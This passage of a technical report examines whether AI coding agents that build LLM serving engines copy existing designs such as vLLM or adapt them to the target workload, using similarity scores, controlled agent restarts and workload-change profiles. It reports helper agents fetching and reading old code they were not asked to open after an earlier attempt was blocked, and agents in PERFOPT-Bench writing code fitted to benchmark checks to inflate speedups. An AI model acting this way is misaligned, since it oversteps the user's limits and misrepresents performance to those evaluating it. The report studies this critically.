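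JPlag found 47 matching tokens between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, for an average similarity of 0.04%. It also reports a maximum similarity, which divides the matched tokens by the length of the shorter program, and this was 1.30%. Together, the two scores imply that version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens and version 6.0.0 more than 200,000, most of them in generated language data. With such a large difference in size, the average would have been only about 3% even if every token of the new version had come from the old one. The maximum is therefore the better measure here, and it is still very low. Average similarity would also understate copying in a comparison of an agent's 14,000-line engine with the whole of SGLang.

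These scores didn't end the argument. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original library, said Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim considered the claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant because the maintainers had ample exposure to the old code, and he wrote that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Corbet adds that Claude's training data surely included the old versions, and that a translation of chardet into Lisp would score low even though most people would agree that it derived from the original.

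Others sided with Blanchard on the legal question. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had found copyrightable material from earlier versions in it. Blanchard notes that no court has yet ruled on a rewrite made with AI.

Blanchard published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude, which show some things that the scores can't. On the first day, one of Claude's helper agents tried to open the old code, and Blanchard blocked it. Two days later, helper agents fetched a central 567-line file from GitHub and read all of it, although he hadn't asked them to. By then Claude had written the detection engine, and the agents were checking how some older options behaved. Blanchard had also pointed Claude to a few old files, which he says were almost entirely his own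 work. The transcripts contain no sign that Claude opened the old detection code itself.

Blanchard may also have carried over ideas from the old code. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original works from that specification. Blanchard wrote the specification after maintaining the old code for more than 12 years, and Claude had seen the code in training. Ideas from vLLM could also reach VibeServe through people, because VibeServe's library and task instructions are written by people who know vLLM well.

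The rewrite looks fairly independent by this report's definition of copying, which depends on whether the old design explains the new system's performance. The old version ran many detectors in parallel, each keeping a running score. The new one passes the text through 12 stages that rule out encodings. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the new version is 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0 and more accurate. The old design can hardly explain that speed. Blanchard has an obvious interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the difference in design in the code, and it is much better evidence for his case than the similarity scores.

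### Similarity that the task forces

Two engines for the same model will resemble each other even if their developers worked independently, because both have to load the same weights, apply the same layers in the same order and accept the same requests. Only similarities beyond these can count as evidence of copying.

To decide whether one program copies another, US courts use a procedure from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 copyright case. The court first describes the allegedly copied program at several levels, from individual lines of code up to its overall purpose (abstraction). It then removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level, such as general ideas, standard programming practices and anything the problem requires (filtration). Finally, it compares only what remains with the other program.

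A court using this procedure filters out ideas. Someone studying whether an agent copied vLLM should filter out only the features that the task requires and keep the ideas, because they may be what the agent copied.

In a serving engine, the names of the model's weights and the format of requests are forced. Keeping a key-value cache is a design choice, but any fast engine will have one. Other choices are much freer, such as how the code divides work between components or which request the engine drops when memory runs out.

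A simple ratio shows how much a shared feature tells us:

strength of evidence = P(feature | copied) / P(feature | developed independently)

If nine in ten independent engines would have a feature, finding it in the agent's engine raises the odds of copying over independent development by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If only one in a hundred would have it, the factor could be as high as 100.

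Repeated runs help to estimate the denominator of this ratio. Kamahori and colleagues gave VibeServe the MacBook JSON task three times, allowing three hours per run. The runs reached 2.08 to 2.30 times the baseline speed with the same main optimisations. All three skipped the model whenever the required format allowed only one next token, cached keys and values, used speculative decoding within the format's rules, and tuned how many tokens to guess at a time. They differed in less important experiments, such as retraining the small guessing model in one run and tying certain work to particular processor cores in another.

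None of these runs copied from the others, but someone who saw only the finished systems could easily suspect that they had. The runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same kind of agent and the same library, which covers both speculative decoding and structured output. Their similarities could come from the task, the library or shared training.

The task doesn't seem to have required every shared choice. Kamahori and colleagues list skipping the model for forced tokens among the changes that made the system slower in the original run on this task. Running the task again without the library would show which choices agents still make. Using agents built on a different company's model would be a further check, though models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code.

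Blanchard makes a similar argument by comparing chardet with three other encoding detectors. They use many of the same techniques, which suggests that the problem leads developers to them. The comparison is sensible, but one of those detectors drew on the same research paper as the original chardet, so some of the similarities may come from that paper. Similarities between vLLM and SGLang may also have a shared source, since their developers can read each other's code.

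### Shared errors and needless features

The best evidence of copying is a shared feature that nobody would choose on purpose. An unusual bug that appears in both vLLM and an agent's engine would be stronger evidence than any number of shared sensible techniques, because developers working separately could arrive at those techniques on their own.

In VibeServe, a correctness check removes many errors before anyone can compare them. Shared errors are therefore most likely to remain in behaviour the check doesn't cover, such as the handling of malformed requests or cancelled connections.

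A shared error also doesn't show where the agent got it. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven language models on completing code where programmers had previously made mistakes. Of the bugs the models produced, 44.44% were identical to the historical ones. Some of these were probably mistakes anyone might make there, and the models are now old. Still, an agent that had never opened vLLM's files could reproduce one of its bugs from memory.

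Features the task doesn't need are a related sign. Suppose an agent writes an engine for one model on one GPU, and the code includes a system for choosing between model types and settings for spreading work across several GPUs. A general engine needs both, so including them suggests that the agent followed a general engine's plan, although some programmers add such things out of habit.

Finding no shared oddities is weaker evidence that a system is independent than finding them is that it was copied. When Claude described chardet from memory, it replaced forgotten details with plausible inventions, so a design copied from memory may lose the oddities that would identify its source.

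### What designers and language models do after seeing an example

Psychologists have used needless features to study copying in people. In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked student designers to design products such as a bicycle rack for a car or a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. Some of them also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, explain that the students who saw the picture tended to repeat its key features, even when those features contradicted the brief and the instructions said to avoid them. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. The flaws help identify copying because a student could arrive at a good feature independently but probably got a harmful one from the picture.

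The effect also appeared in experienced designers, according to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, but *Fixation Effects* (1993) reports that later attempts to reproduce it were largely unsuccessful. In some of those attempts, apparent fixation was closely related to how familiar people already were with existing designs. AI agents present a similar problem, because hiding an example makes little difference if the agent already learned it in training.

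*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises research on design contests, which found that entrants who could see the leading submissions produced better but less original work on average. VibeServe's library clearly raised the quality of the agents' engines, but Kamahori and colleagues didn't measure whether it also made the engines less original.

Recent tests have found similar behaviour in language models, at least small ones. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) asked code models to complete a function that followed another function, which was either finished or left as a stub. In one set of tests on three models, seeing the stub raised the share of functions left unfinished by 84.5 to 97.3 percentage points. An unfinished function is useless here, so this closely parallels the flawed pictures. But the effect disappeared when models answered freely in a chat format, where they wrote the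 requested function and usually completed the stub as well. Coding agents work more like chat models than plain code completion, so the large effect may not carry over to them.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models retried problems they had failed. When the models could see their failed program, 33 to 68% of their new attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh. Telling the models what had gone wrong hardly changed how closely they stuck to the old code. This fits the behaviour of VibeServe's seeded agents, which made small changes to SGLang and were slow to replace whole layers. However, those agents used far larger models and had many rounds to reconsider.

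Some research uses the term fixation more loosely. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, had ten novice designers create office chairs with ChatGPT and an image generator, and concluded that the tools restricted the variety of designs. They didn't compare designs made with and without a particular example, so their study provides little evidence about copying from a reference. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests asking a model to make its ideas different from one another, which an engine developer could easily try.

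### Planting a harmless peculiarity

Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on coding agents by adding a peculiarity to the reference material and checking whether it appears in the finished system. Mapmakers have similarly added invented streets to their maps to help them recognise copies.

VibeServe would make it easy to test whether agents copy details from its library, because it copies the library into the workspace at the start of each run. Half the runs could get the normal file on prefix caching, and the other half a version whose example code leaves the last block of the cache permanently unused. This would waste a tiny amount of memory and serve no purpose. If agents leave the block unused in many of the runs with the altered file and in none of the others, the altered file must have caused it. The difference between the two rates estimates how often agents copy that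 detail.

The peculiarity should affect speed and correctness too little for an agent to remove it while fixing something else. The file shouldn't present it as a rule, because an agent that reproduced it would then only be obeying instructions. It should also be new, so that the agent can't have learned it in training. Researchers could plant several at different levels, such as an odd variable name, an unusual default value and an unnecessary step in the scheduler. An agent that reproduces only the variable name has probably pasted some text, while one that writes fresh code that includes the unnecessary step has followed the design.

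A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a careful agent might take the whole design from the file and leave out the pointless block. The test also can't detect what an agent remembers from training, since researchers can plant peculiarities only in material they control. A positive result would show that the agent copied from the file, but not how much of the engine's speed came from what it copied, or whether the agent would have made the same choices for a different workload.

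## Did the target workload cause the design choices?

An agent can take an idea from vLLM and still have a good reason to use it on the target workload. Whether the workload was the reason depends on what the agent would have built if it had seen different evidence. Suppose an engine guesses seven tokens ahead because the agent measured the model's replies and found them easy to predict. Less predictable replies should then have led to shorter guesses, or to none. If the agent would have picked seven anyway, the workload didn't cause the choice, even if seven is the best number.

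*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of counterfactual to define an agent. A firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat falls between these cases. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the installed thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

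A finished serving engine is mostly like the thermostat, so we have to apply the test to the design process and change the evidence before the agent makes its choice. (Changing the traffic on a finished engine tests how well the design carries over, not why the agent chose it.) For a choice such as turning on speculative decoding, the quantity to estimate is

effect of the evidence = P(choice | evidence A) − P(choice | evidence B)

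with the same agent, starting point and time limit in both cases. A result of zero doesn't prove copying. Continuous batching helps almost any busy server, so a careful designer would include it whatever the measurements showed.

### What ServerBench asks agents to build

*ServerBench* includes a small experiment of this kind within a larger benchmark. Each agent gets eight hours, a language model's weights, one or two Nvidia L40 GPUs, and a minimal server built on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which handles one request at a time and keeps nothing from earlier requests. The agent also gets reference configurations, tools for measuring speed, and a description of the performance test, but has no internet access.

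The workload replays recorded coding-agent sessions. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains how these differ from ordinary chats: the context grows at every turn, requests share long openings, tools add pauses, and helper agents work in parallel. The engine's developers (vLLM, 2026) report that the median session has 43 turns, the median input is 142,000 tokens, and the median output is 444 tokens. The replay preserves the lengths, shared openings and order of requests but replaces the private text. Each request waits for the responses it depends on, so a slow server gets through less work.

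The agent also decides how many sessions to serve at once. Serving more sessions can bring in more money but makes each response slower, and a response counts only if it meets set limits on TTFT and TPOT. The researchers took these limits from SGLang's own latencies on the same task. The score is the value of the responses that meet both limits, divided by the cost of the GPUs:

score = (sum of *v* over responses within both limits) / (*d* × *r* × *W*/3600)

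Here *d* is the number of GPUs, *r* is the hourly price of each, and *W* is the length of the test in seconds. The value *v* of a response is the total price of its input and output tokens, at fixed rates. For example, two GPUs at $0.82 an hour each cost about $0.83 for a test of just over half an hour. If the timely responses are worth $3.65, the score is 3.65/0.83, or 4.40.

Almost all of this value comes from the input. At the prices for Qwen3.5 9B, 142,000 input tokens are worth about 1.5 cents and 444 output tokens less than a hundredth of a cent. The score also counts cached input at full price, so a server that caches earlier turns earns money for text it barely has to process. Every system the researchers audited did this, but any sensible designer would, so it is little evidence of how closely an agent studied the workload.

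### High scores and their possible sources

Eleven models each attempted three tasks, for 33 entries. Of these, 22 produced a system that passed the final checks, and 13 beat the stronger of vLLM and SGLang. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6 Astra beat it on all three tasks, though GPT 6 Astra won one of them by only 1.48 to 1.47.

| Model served | Best agent | Agent's score | Strongest engine | Engine's score | Ratio |
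|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.97 | vLLM | 0.61 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.40 | SGLang | 1.62 | 2.71 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.64 | vLLM | 1.47 | 1.80 |

The ratios may somewhat overstate the agents' results. The researchers chose how many sessions each engine would serve by its total value, before applying the latency limits, whereas the agents could choose their load with the limits in mind. The researchers also report no search over the engines' options like the one in *InferenceBench*, which greatly improved on vLLM's defaults.

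To verify a system, the researchers rebuilt it on a fresh machine and ran it on newly sampled sessions. They checked that it processed whole prompts, followed the original model's predictions and answered held-out questions about as accurately as a plain version of the model. A second AI agent and human reviewers then inspected the code and the agent's recorded actions. One server failed when it stalled on a 315,000-token prompt, because its rule for admitting requests left prompts of certain lengths waiting forever. Another crashed when it stored the same shared opening twice.

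Reviewers looked for shortcuts such as shortening prompts, lowering the model's precision, substituting another model and tampering with the timing. *ServerBench* doesn't list running or copying an existing engine among the banned shortcuts, and its appendices report no case of either. The reviewers had no stated reason to look for reuse, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none occurred. The bugs suggest that at least some agents wrote their own code, since an unmodified copy of a mature engine would be unlikely to have them.

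New code could still follow an old design. The higher-scoring systems tended to combine more techniques, including speculative decoding, scheduling that accounts for the latency limits, and moving stored state into the computer's main memory. An agent could have learned all of these in training and used them regardless of the workload, so the scores don't show whether the workload influenced the design.

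### The same agent with and without workload evidence

Agents disagreed about prompt lookup on Gemma E4B. This form of speculative decoding guesses the next words from phrases already in the text, so it helps only when the text repeats.

Claude Opus 5 tested prompt lookup on random text, found no benefit and left it out. Opus 5.5 also found no benefit at first, but then examined 60 replies from the replayed sessions and discovered a fault in its simulator. After fixing the fault, it measured 2.09 to 2.34 accepted tokens per step and adopted the technique. This contrast suggests that workload evidence mattered, but Opus 5.5 is also a newer model and might have made the better choice for other reasons.

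The researchers removed that difference by restarting Opus 5 twice from the same saved version of its project, with the same task and two hours each time. In one run, the agent received 205 replies that its own server had produced during development, and measurements of how well prompt lookup would have worked on them. In the other run, it received neither. The agent adopted speculative decoding only in the run with this feedback.

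The researchers then tested both final servers on two new samples of sessions. The informed agent's server scored 0.888 and 1.148, compared with 0.786 and 0.878 for the other, or 1.13 and 1.31 times the value. Most of the gain came from processing more work, and a little from meeting the latency limits more often.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends a similar design. It argues that supporting a claim about why an agent did something requires running the same agent from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the proposed cause. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), researchers apply this idea to search agents by deleting one document from the results at one step and replaying the run from there, so any later difference in behaviour is due to the missing document.

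The equal time limits in the two arms matter because agents often improve their work when they get another attempt. In *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), agents revised finished projects after detailed feedback, and their scores rose by 10.05 percentage points on average. Without a matched arm, we couldn't tell how much of such a gain came from the feedback and how much from the extra time. In the Opus 5 experiment, both arms had the extra time.

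But with only one run in each arm, chance could explain the difference. If Opus 5 adopted speculative decoding half the time regardless of feedback, one pair in four would still show adoption only in the informed arm. Speculative decoding also may not explain the whole difference in score, because each agent had two hours to make other changes.

The feedback included both the replies and the prompt-lookup measurements, and the measurements may have reminded the agent of a technique it had already rejected. A third arm could provide only the replies, to see whether the agent would think of testing prompt lookup on them. A fourth could provide measurements from random text, where prompt lookup performs poorly. If the agent adopted the technique in that arm too, the reminder would explain its choice better than the evidence would.

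Even with these doubts, the experiment is better evidence of adaptation than a high score is. If repeated runs give the same result, the informed agent chose prompt lookup because of facts about the workload, so the choice wasn't copying as this report defines it, even though prompt lookup is an existing method that vLLM supports. But this was only one choice, and the informed server still scored far below the 2.97 that Sonnet 5.5 reached on the same task.

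### Why random text gave the wrong answer

To find out what the random test had missed, the researchers simulated prompt lookup on 131 requests, using real and synthetic text of the same lengths. The engine guessed up to seven tokens per step. These are the average numbers of tokens produced per step, including the one that the full model always supplies:

| | Real replies | Synthetic replies |
|---|---|---|
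| Real prompts | 2.635 | 1.246 |
| Synthetic prompts | 1.744 | 1.244 |

Real replies were fairly predictable even without their prompts, so they must often repeat their own text. Real prompts improved prediction only when the replies were also real, because synthetic replies are unlikely to quote the prompt. An agent that tests only synthetic text would conclude that prompt lookup saves very little.

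The same evidence affects how many tokens the engine should guess. Suppose each guess has a chance *a* of being right if all the earlier ones were. With *K* guesses, the expected number of tokens per step is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*K*

An *a* of about 0.63 reproduces the figure for real text. The seventh guess adds 0.63⁷, or about 0.04 tokens, which is 1.5% of the total. If each extra guess makes a step about 1% slower, the seventh is just worth making. For synthetic text, *a* is about 0.2, so a fourth guess adds only 0.0016 tokens, or about 0.1% of the total. Real text doesn't follow such a simple rule, but the researchers' simulation gave a similar answer. With an assumed slowdown of about this size, the best number of guesses was 7 for real replies and 3 for synthetic text.

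The researchers then changed only the number of guesses in the server that Opus 5.5 had built for Gemma E4B, with 40 sessions running. Seven guesses gave a 3.0% gain over three on one sample of sessions and a 3.9% gain on another. The gain is small, and two samples are too few to measure it precisely, but because only one setting changed, the comparison shows that the workload should affect the choice. The researchers made the comparison themselves, so it doesn't show that an agent would make that choice.

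Random text can also make speculative decoding look too good. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) found that random prompts overstated throughput by 23% on average for GPT-OSS 120B with a trained draft model. A model sometimes answers random tokens with a stock acknowledgement of the noise, which is very easy to guess. At other times it writes about a topic suggested by a few of the words, which is usually harder to guess. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on both the model and the speculative decoding method.

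Opus 5's original decision would have been right on some other servers. Abramovich and colleagues found that, with 32 requests at a time, guessing from phrases in the text slowed Llama 3.3 70B to 0.88 times its normal speed and GPT-OSS 120B to 0.29 times. In another test, longer drafts worked better when few requests were running, and shorter drafts worked better when many were. No fixed rule is right everywhere, so this decision is a good test of whether an agent responds to evidence.

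The ServerBench text may differ from that of real coding sessions because the replay uses reconstructed prompts instead of the originals, and the timed test makes the model continue to the recorded length even if it would have stopped earlier. In SEIS, forcing answers to a fixed length made some of them repetitive and easy to predict. The same effect may explain some of the predictability on Gemma. The informed agent adapted to the replay, but we don't know whether prompt lookup would help as much in real coding sessions.

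### What the record of an agent's decisions can show

Controlled restarts are expensive, so researchers usually have to rely on records of what agents did and wrote during ordinary runs. For each decision in these records, *ServerBench* labelled what prompted the change, whether the agent tested it under conditions relevant to the workload, what the test showed and what the agent did next.

In runs that scored at least twice as high as the strongest engine, 49% of the changes that agents kept followed an improvement on a workload-relevant test, compared with 25% in failed runs. Agents kept changes without any such test 13% of the time in these best runs and 40% of the time in failed runs. The best runs had a usable replay of the workload running after a median of 0.90 hours, compared with 2.96 hours for runs whose systems passed the checks but scored below the strongest engine.

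These differences fit the idea that good designs come from studying the workload, but they could also arise because stronger models are better at both testing and writing engines, even if the tests rarely affect their design choices. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* warns about this problem with labels that people or AI judges assign to finished runs. Such labels can show that a test came before a decision, but not what the agent would have done without the test.

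Some individual records are more convincing than the averages. On Gemma, Sonnet 5.5 compared different loads on the same sample of sessions. Serving 36 sessions produced more total value than serving 32, but more responses missed the limit on time per token, so the agent submitted 32. Its recorded reason matches the measurement, and a different measurement would probably have led to a different number. The choice of load also had a large effect, as the same finished server scored 1.30 with two sessions and 2.97 with 32.

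Records can also rule out the workload as the cause of a design, if they show that the agent fixed the design before it measured anything or read about the requests. A missing measurement at one step is weaker evidence, because human programmers often leave measurements out too. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) examined proposed speed improvements to open-source projects and found that both people and agents commonly reported some validation but rarely gave measurements or discussed trade-offs.

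Giving agents more workload evidence generally seems to improve results. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* gave one agent a tool that runs workloads and locates bottlenecks.

In this 2026 benchmark, the agent's average score over 65 tasks rose from 39.4 to 47.7 with the tool, although its score fell on one of the systems. The comparison uses a single run with the tool, and it measures the quality of the result, not whether the agent changed a particular decision.

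### A design fitted to an unusually light sample

Evidence from the workload can also lead an agent to a bad design. In one run on Qwen3.8 27B, Opus 5.5 raised the load from 10 sessions to 16 and revised the scheduling, and its score rose from 2.20 to 2.99. It recognised that the server was overloaded and that the two scores came from different samples of sessions, but it judged the extra value worth the delays. Near the deadline, a version with repaired scheduling was still warming up, so the agent went back to the one that had scored 2.99 in a single completed 15-minute test.

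In the final test, the same code scored only 0.48, mainly because most of the server's responses arrived too late to count. The share of value that met the latency limits had fallen from 76.0% to 16.8%. Total value per dollar before the limits, calculated by dividing each score by its share, fell much less, from about 3.9 to 2.9.

The researchers at *ServerBench* traced this to the sample. They generated 128 more samples and counted how many independent streams of requests were ready to run at the start of each. The agent's sample was near the fourth percentile, so almost all the others began with more work waiting, while the final sample was near the median. This check took 7.71 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the agent could have run it before choosing its load. (The 2.64 that Opus 5.5 scored on this task belongs to a different submission, which served eight sessions.)

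By the causal test, the agent adapted this design to evidence about the workload, because a heavier sample would probably have led it to choose a lower load. But that evidence came from a chance feature of one sample, so the agent overfitted to the benchmark rather than specialising usefully. An experiment on an agent's choices should therefore vary features of the real workload, such as how predictable the replies are, and separately check that the agent reacts less strongly to chance differences between samples.

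### Switching off the workload-specific part

A simpler test is to switch off one feature of a finished system and measure the system again. Kamahori and colleagues did this with prefix caching in the Olmo-Hybrid run that started from vLLM. Throughput was 74.98 tokens per second with caching and 6.04 without it. The other changes in the run can't explain this 12.4-fold difference, because both measurements included them.

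The test doesn't show who devised the feature. vLLM already had prefix caching for this kind of model. The researchers write in their main text that the agents added caching specific to the workload, but none of the code changes listed for the run is a new caching method. Throughput jumped from 10.33 to 76.01 tokens per second in the fourth round, which is logged as a fix to the server's endpoint that let all 20 requests finish reliably.

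A better comparison would replace the agents' version with vLLM's ordinary caching instead of removing caching altogether. The total gain then splits into two factors:

agents' version / no caching = (ordinary caching / no caching) × (agents' version / ordinary caching)

If vLLM's ordinary caching had reached 60 tokens per second, for example, the agents' additions would account for only a 1.25-fold speedup, and vLLM's developers would deserve credit for the remaining 9.9-fold speedup. The storage test in Bespoke OLAP, the database study, is better designed because it compared the agent's own layout with a plain column layout that still worked.

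Even a large second factor wouldn't show that the workload caused the choice. An agent that turns on prefix caching in every project would have produced the same 12.4-fold difference here. To test whether the workload was the cause, researchers could restart the agent from the same code, give it measurements from prompts that share no text, and see whether it still works on caching. The switch-off test is most useful for finding components that don't help at all. If removing a component changes neither speed nor correctness on the target workload, the agent may have included it because general engines have one.

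## What happens when the workload is changed?

Researchers can also test a finished system on different traffic to see whether it keeps its speed advantage. Kamahori and colleagues did this with six of the systems that VibeServe's agents built. They froze the code, usually changed one property of the workload at a time, and measured an existing engine on the same traffic as a baseline. This gives each system a profile, which lists its speed relative to the baseline under different conditions.

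Copying, specialisation and overfitting should each produce a different pattern of results when the workload changes. A copy of a general engine should perform much like that engine on every workload, because the two share a design. A specialised system should outperform the general engine on the target workload, but its lead should shrink as the feature it exploits disappears. For example, an engine built around a long shared prompt should have little advantage when requests share nothing. A system overfitted to the benchmark should slow down badly or crash even after changes that leave the exploited feature in place, such as sending 19 requests instead of 20.

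### The ordinary server stays level with vLLM

The agents developed their Llama-3.1-8B server on answers of at most 128 tokens. Kamahori and colleagues then tried long prompts with short answers (7,168 tokens in, 128 out) and short prompts with long answers (256 in, 1,024 out), with 4 to 128 requests at once. In all ten conditions, the server produced 0.96 to 1.03 times as many tokens per second as vLLM.

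The flat profile is good evidence that the server doesn't depend on accidental details of its benchmark. But it doesn't show whether the server is a copy of vLLM, because a copy and a sound general engine designed independently would both have a flat profile. SGLang, which comes from a different team, had throughput within about 5% of vLLM's on the original version of this workload.

Some of the flatness probably comes from the hardware. With long prompts and at least 64 requests, the agents' server and vLLM, with or without speculative decoding, all produced 531 to 541 tokens per second. The GPU was presumably near its limit, so most competent engines would have reached about the same speed under those conditions.

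The choice of baseline also affects the ratios. Those above use the faster of two vLLM configurations, one with speculative decoding and one without. Against plain vLLM alone, the agents' server would have appeared 3.56 times as fast with long answers and four requests, but no faster with long prompts and 128 requests. That difference might have looked like specialisation. But turning on vLLM's own speculative decoding produces almost the same pattern, making vLLM 3.46 times as fast in the first case and 0.99 times as fast in the second. A fair profile therefore needs a baseline tuned separately for each condition.

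### The code-editing server needs a prediction

The code-editing server shows the pattern expected of specialisation. The table gives the median tokens per second for each request. The baseline is vLLM with the EAGLE3 draft model. The original ratio was measured again and differs somewhat from the headline 2.0.

| Workload | Agents' server | vLLM with draft model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Python files, one request at a time) | 284.3 | 122.7 | 2.32 |
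| C++ files | 396.1 | 122.5 | 3.24 |
| Java files | 340.8 | 107.2 | 3.18 |
| Files four times as long | 333.2 | 86.6 | 3.85 |
| Four requests at once | 71.2 | 100.6 | 0.71 |
| No prediction | 38.5 | 122.7 | 0.31 |
| Prediction taken from another file | 38.4 | 122.7 | 0.31 |

Changing the language or file length does not remove the feature the server exploits, because the old file still predicts most of the new one, and the server's lead even grows. Without a usable prediction, the server falls back to ordinary decoding and runs slightly slower than plain vLLM's 40.8 tokens per second. A wrong prediction does not slow it any further.

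The result with four requests has a different cause. The server handles requests one after another, so each gets almost exactly a quarter of the original speed. Predicted outputs don't require serial handling. The agents optimised for a benchmark that sent one request at a time, so they had no reason to build anything else. This would be a reasonable simplification for one programmer's editor, but a serious defect for a company serving many programmers.

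An operator can use the profile to estimate whether the server suits real traffic. Suppose requests arrive one at a time and a share *p* of the output comes with a usable prediction. The agents' server takes the same average time per token as vLLM with its draft model when

*p*/284.3 + (1 − *p*)/38.5 = 1/122.7

This gives *p* ≈ 0.79. If fewer than about four-fifths of the output tokens come with good predictions, vLLM with a draft model is the better choice.

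### The shared-prefix server fails on small changes

The server for Olmo-Hybrid-7B does much worse. Its target workload is 20 simultaneous requests that share 32,768 tokens and produce 128 tokens each. Speeds are in total output tokens per second, and the baseline is vLLM.

| Workload | Agents' server | vLLM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 22.8 | 3.06 |
| One new request per second | 53.0 | 21.4 | 2.47 |
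| Shared text of 16,384 tokens | 87.2 | 133.6 | 0.65 |
| 256 output tokens | Failed, 0 of 20 completed | 37.4 | – |
| 8 requests | Failed, 0 of 8 completed | 57.6 | – |

With 256 output tokens, the memory set aside for the key-value cache filled up. With eight requests, the server waited forever for a full batch of 20. Both changes keep the long shared prompt, so both failures are signs of overfitting.

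The waiting may also affect the test in which one request arrives each second. If the server starts generating only when the twentieth request arrives, the first user waits at least 19 seconds. The total time of about 48 seconds would fit this, but the researchers report only throughput for this test, which doesn't show how long each user waited.

The exploited feature is almost as strong with the shorter prompt. Caching a prefix of 16,384 tokens cuts the number of prompt tokens to process from 330,240 to 18,944, a factor of 17.4, compared with 18.6 for the original prompt. The agents' server ran faster on the shorter prompt but lost its lead because vLLM sped up far more, finishing the whole job in about 19 seconds while the agents' server took about 29. The agents' server therefore seems slower than vLLM at the rest of the work, which wasn't visible in the original comparison.

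### The speech, JSON and image systems keep their leads

The speech server was faster than the vLLM plug-in under all six changes. It was 1.51 times as fast with one audio stream, 3.60 times with eight, 1.21 times with 64, and 3.08 times on recordings from a different collection. The other two changes were to the length of the audio pieces. The largest lead, 8.17 times, came with two-second pieces, but it's unclear whether that was the target length, because Kamahori and colleagues give the target as two seconds in one part of their paper and half a second in another.

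The JSON system ran 2.26 times as fast as mlx_lm on schemas that the agents hadn't used during optimisation, compared with 2.6 times on the original set. The MacBook image system's speedup barely changed, at 6.26 times, when each image took 50 refinement steps instead of 20. On 60 new prompts the speedup was 4.4 times, but those images were also larger, so we can't tell which change reduced it. The image system reuses old results to save work, which could have harmed quality on unfamiliar prompts. Its images matched their prompts as well as the baseline's did, and scored 2% lower for aesthetic quality and 3.5% higher for technical quality.

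These results are evidence against overfitting, but they provide little evidence about specialisation, because none of the changes removed the workload feature that each system exploits. In every test, the audio arrived in pieces, the answers had to follow a schema, and the images took many steps. A system that was simply better than a weak baseline would also have beaten it on every workload. One test for specialisation would be to send the speech server each recording in a single piece, so that it had no earlier encoder output to reuse.

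### A simple measure of how much a lead depends on the target

The following measure is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from the studies. Let *r* be a system's speed divided by the baseline's:

*S* = ln(*r* on the target workload / *r* on the changed workload)

*S* is 0 if the lead stays the same, positive if it shrinks, and negative if it grows. Because *S* uses a logarithm, halving and doubling the lead give values of equal size and opposite sign.

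For code editing without a prediction, *S* = ln(2.32/0.31), or about 2.0, which means the lead shrank by a factor of 7.5. For the shared-prefix server with the shorter prompt, *S* = ln(3.06/0.65), or about 1.5, a reduction by a factor of 4.7. Moving the code-editing server from Python to C++ gives an *S* of −0.3. The ordinary server's worst result gives an *S* of only about 0.04 if we take its original ratio as 1.

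A large *S* can come from the system slowing down or from the baseline speeding up. We can separate the two:

*S* = ln(system's speed on target / after change) − ln(baseline's speed on target / after change)

For code editing, the slowdown of the agents' server accounts for the full 2.0, because vLLM doesn't use predictions and ran at the same speed with and without them. For the shared prefix, the agents' server sped up a little (−0.22) and vLLM sped up a lot (−1.77), so *S* = −0.22 − (−1.77) = 1.55. Reporting both speeds along with the ratio therefore helps readers avoid mistaking a large *S* for a slowdown.

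Crashes need separate treatment because a ratio of zero makes *S* infinite. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help, since the result then depends on the number chosen. For the shared-prefix server, 0.01 would give 5.7 and 0.001 would give 8.0. It's better to report how many requests were completed and calculate *S* only for workloads that both systems finished. A crash may also be easy to repair. Limiting how long the server waits for a full batch would probably fix the failure with eight requests, and the researchers could then measure the repaired server's speed.

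### Is a steep profile specialisation or overfitting?

A large *S* isn't enough to distinguish useful specialisation from fragility. The same drop might make the system useless to one operator and never matter to another, depending on whether their real workload would vary in the way the test did.

Studies of smaller programs disagree about which changes are fair. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up 12 deliberately slow programs. Some agents studied how the benchmark checked the programs and wrote code to fit those checks. These shortcuts produced raw speedups of up to 492.8 times, whereas no verified speedup exceeded 24 times. Cui and colleagues would count a gain only if the method still works on changed workloads or test data. They also accept that fitting a program to one fixed deployment can be sound engineering, so benchmark designers have to decide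 whether to measure gains that carry over to other workloads or gains specific to one deployment.

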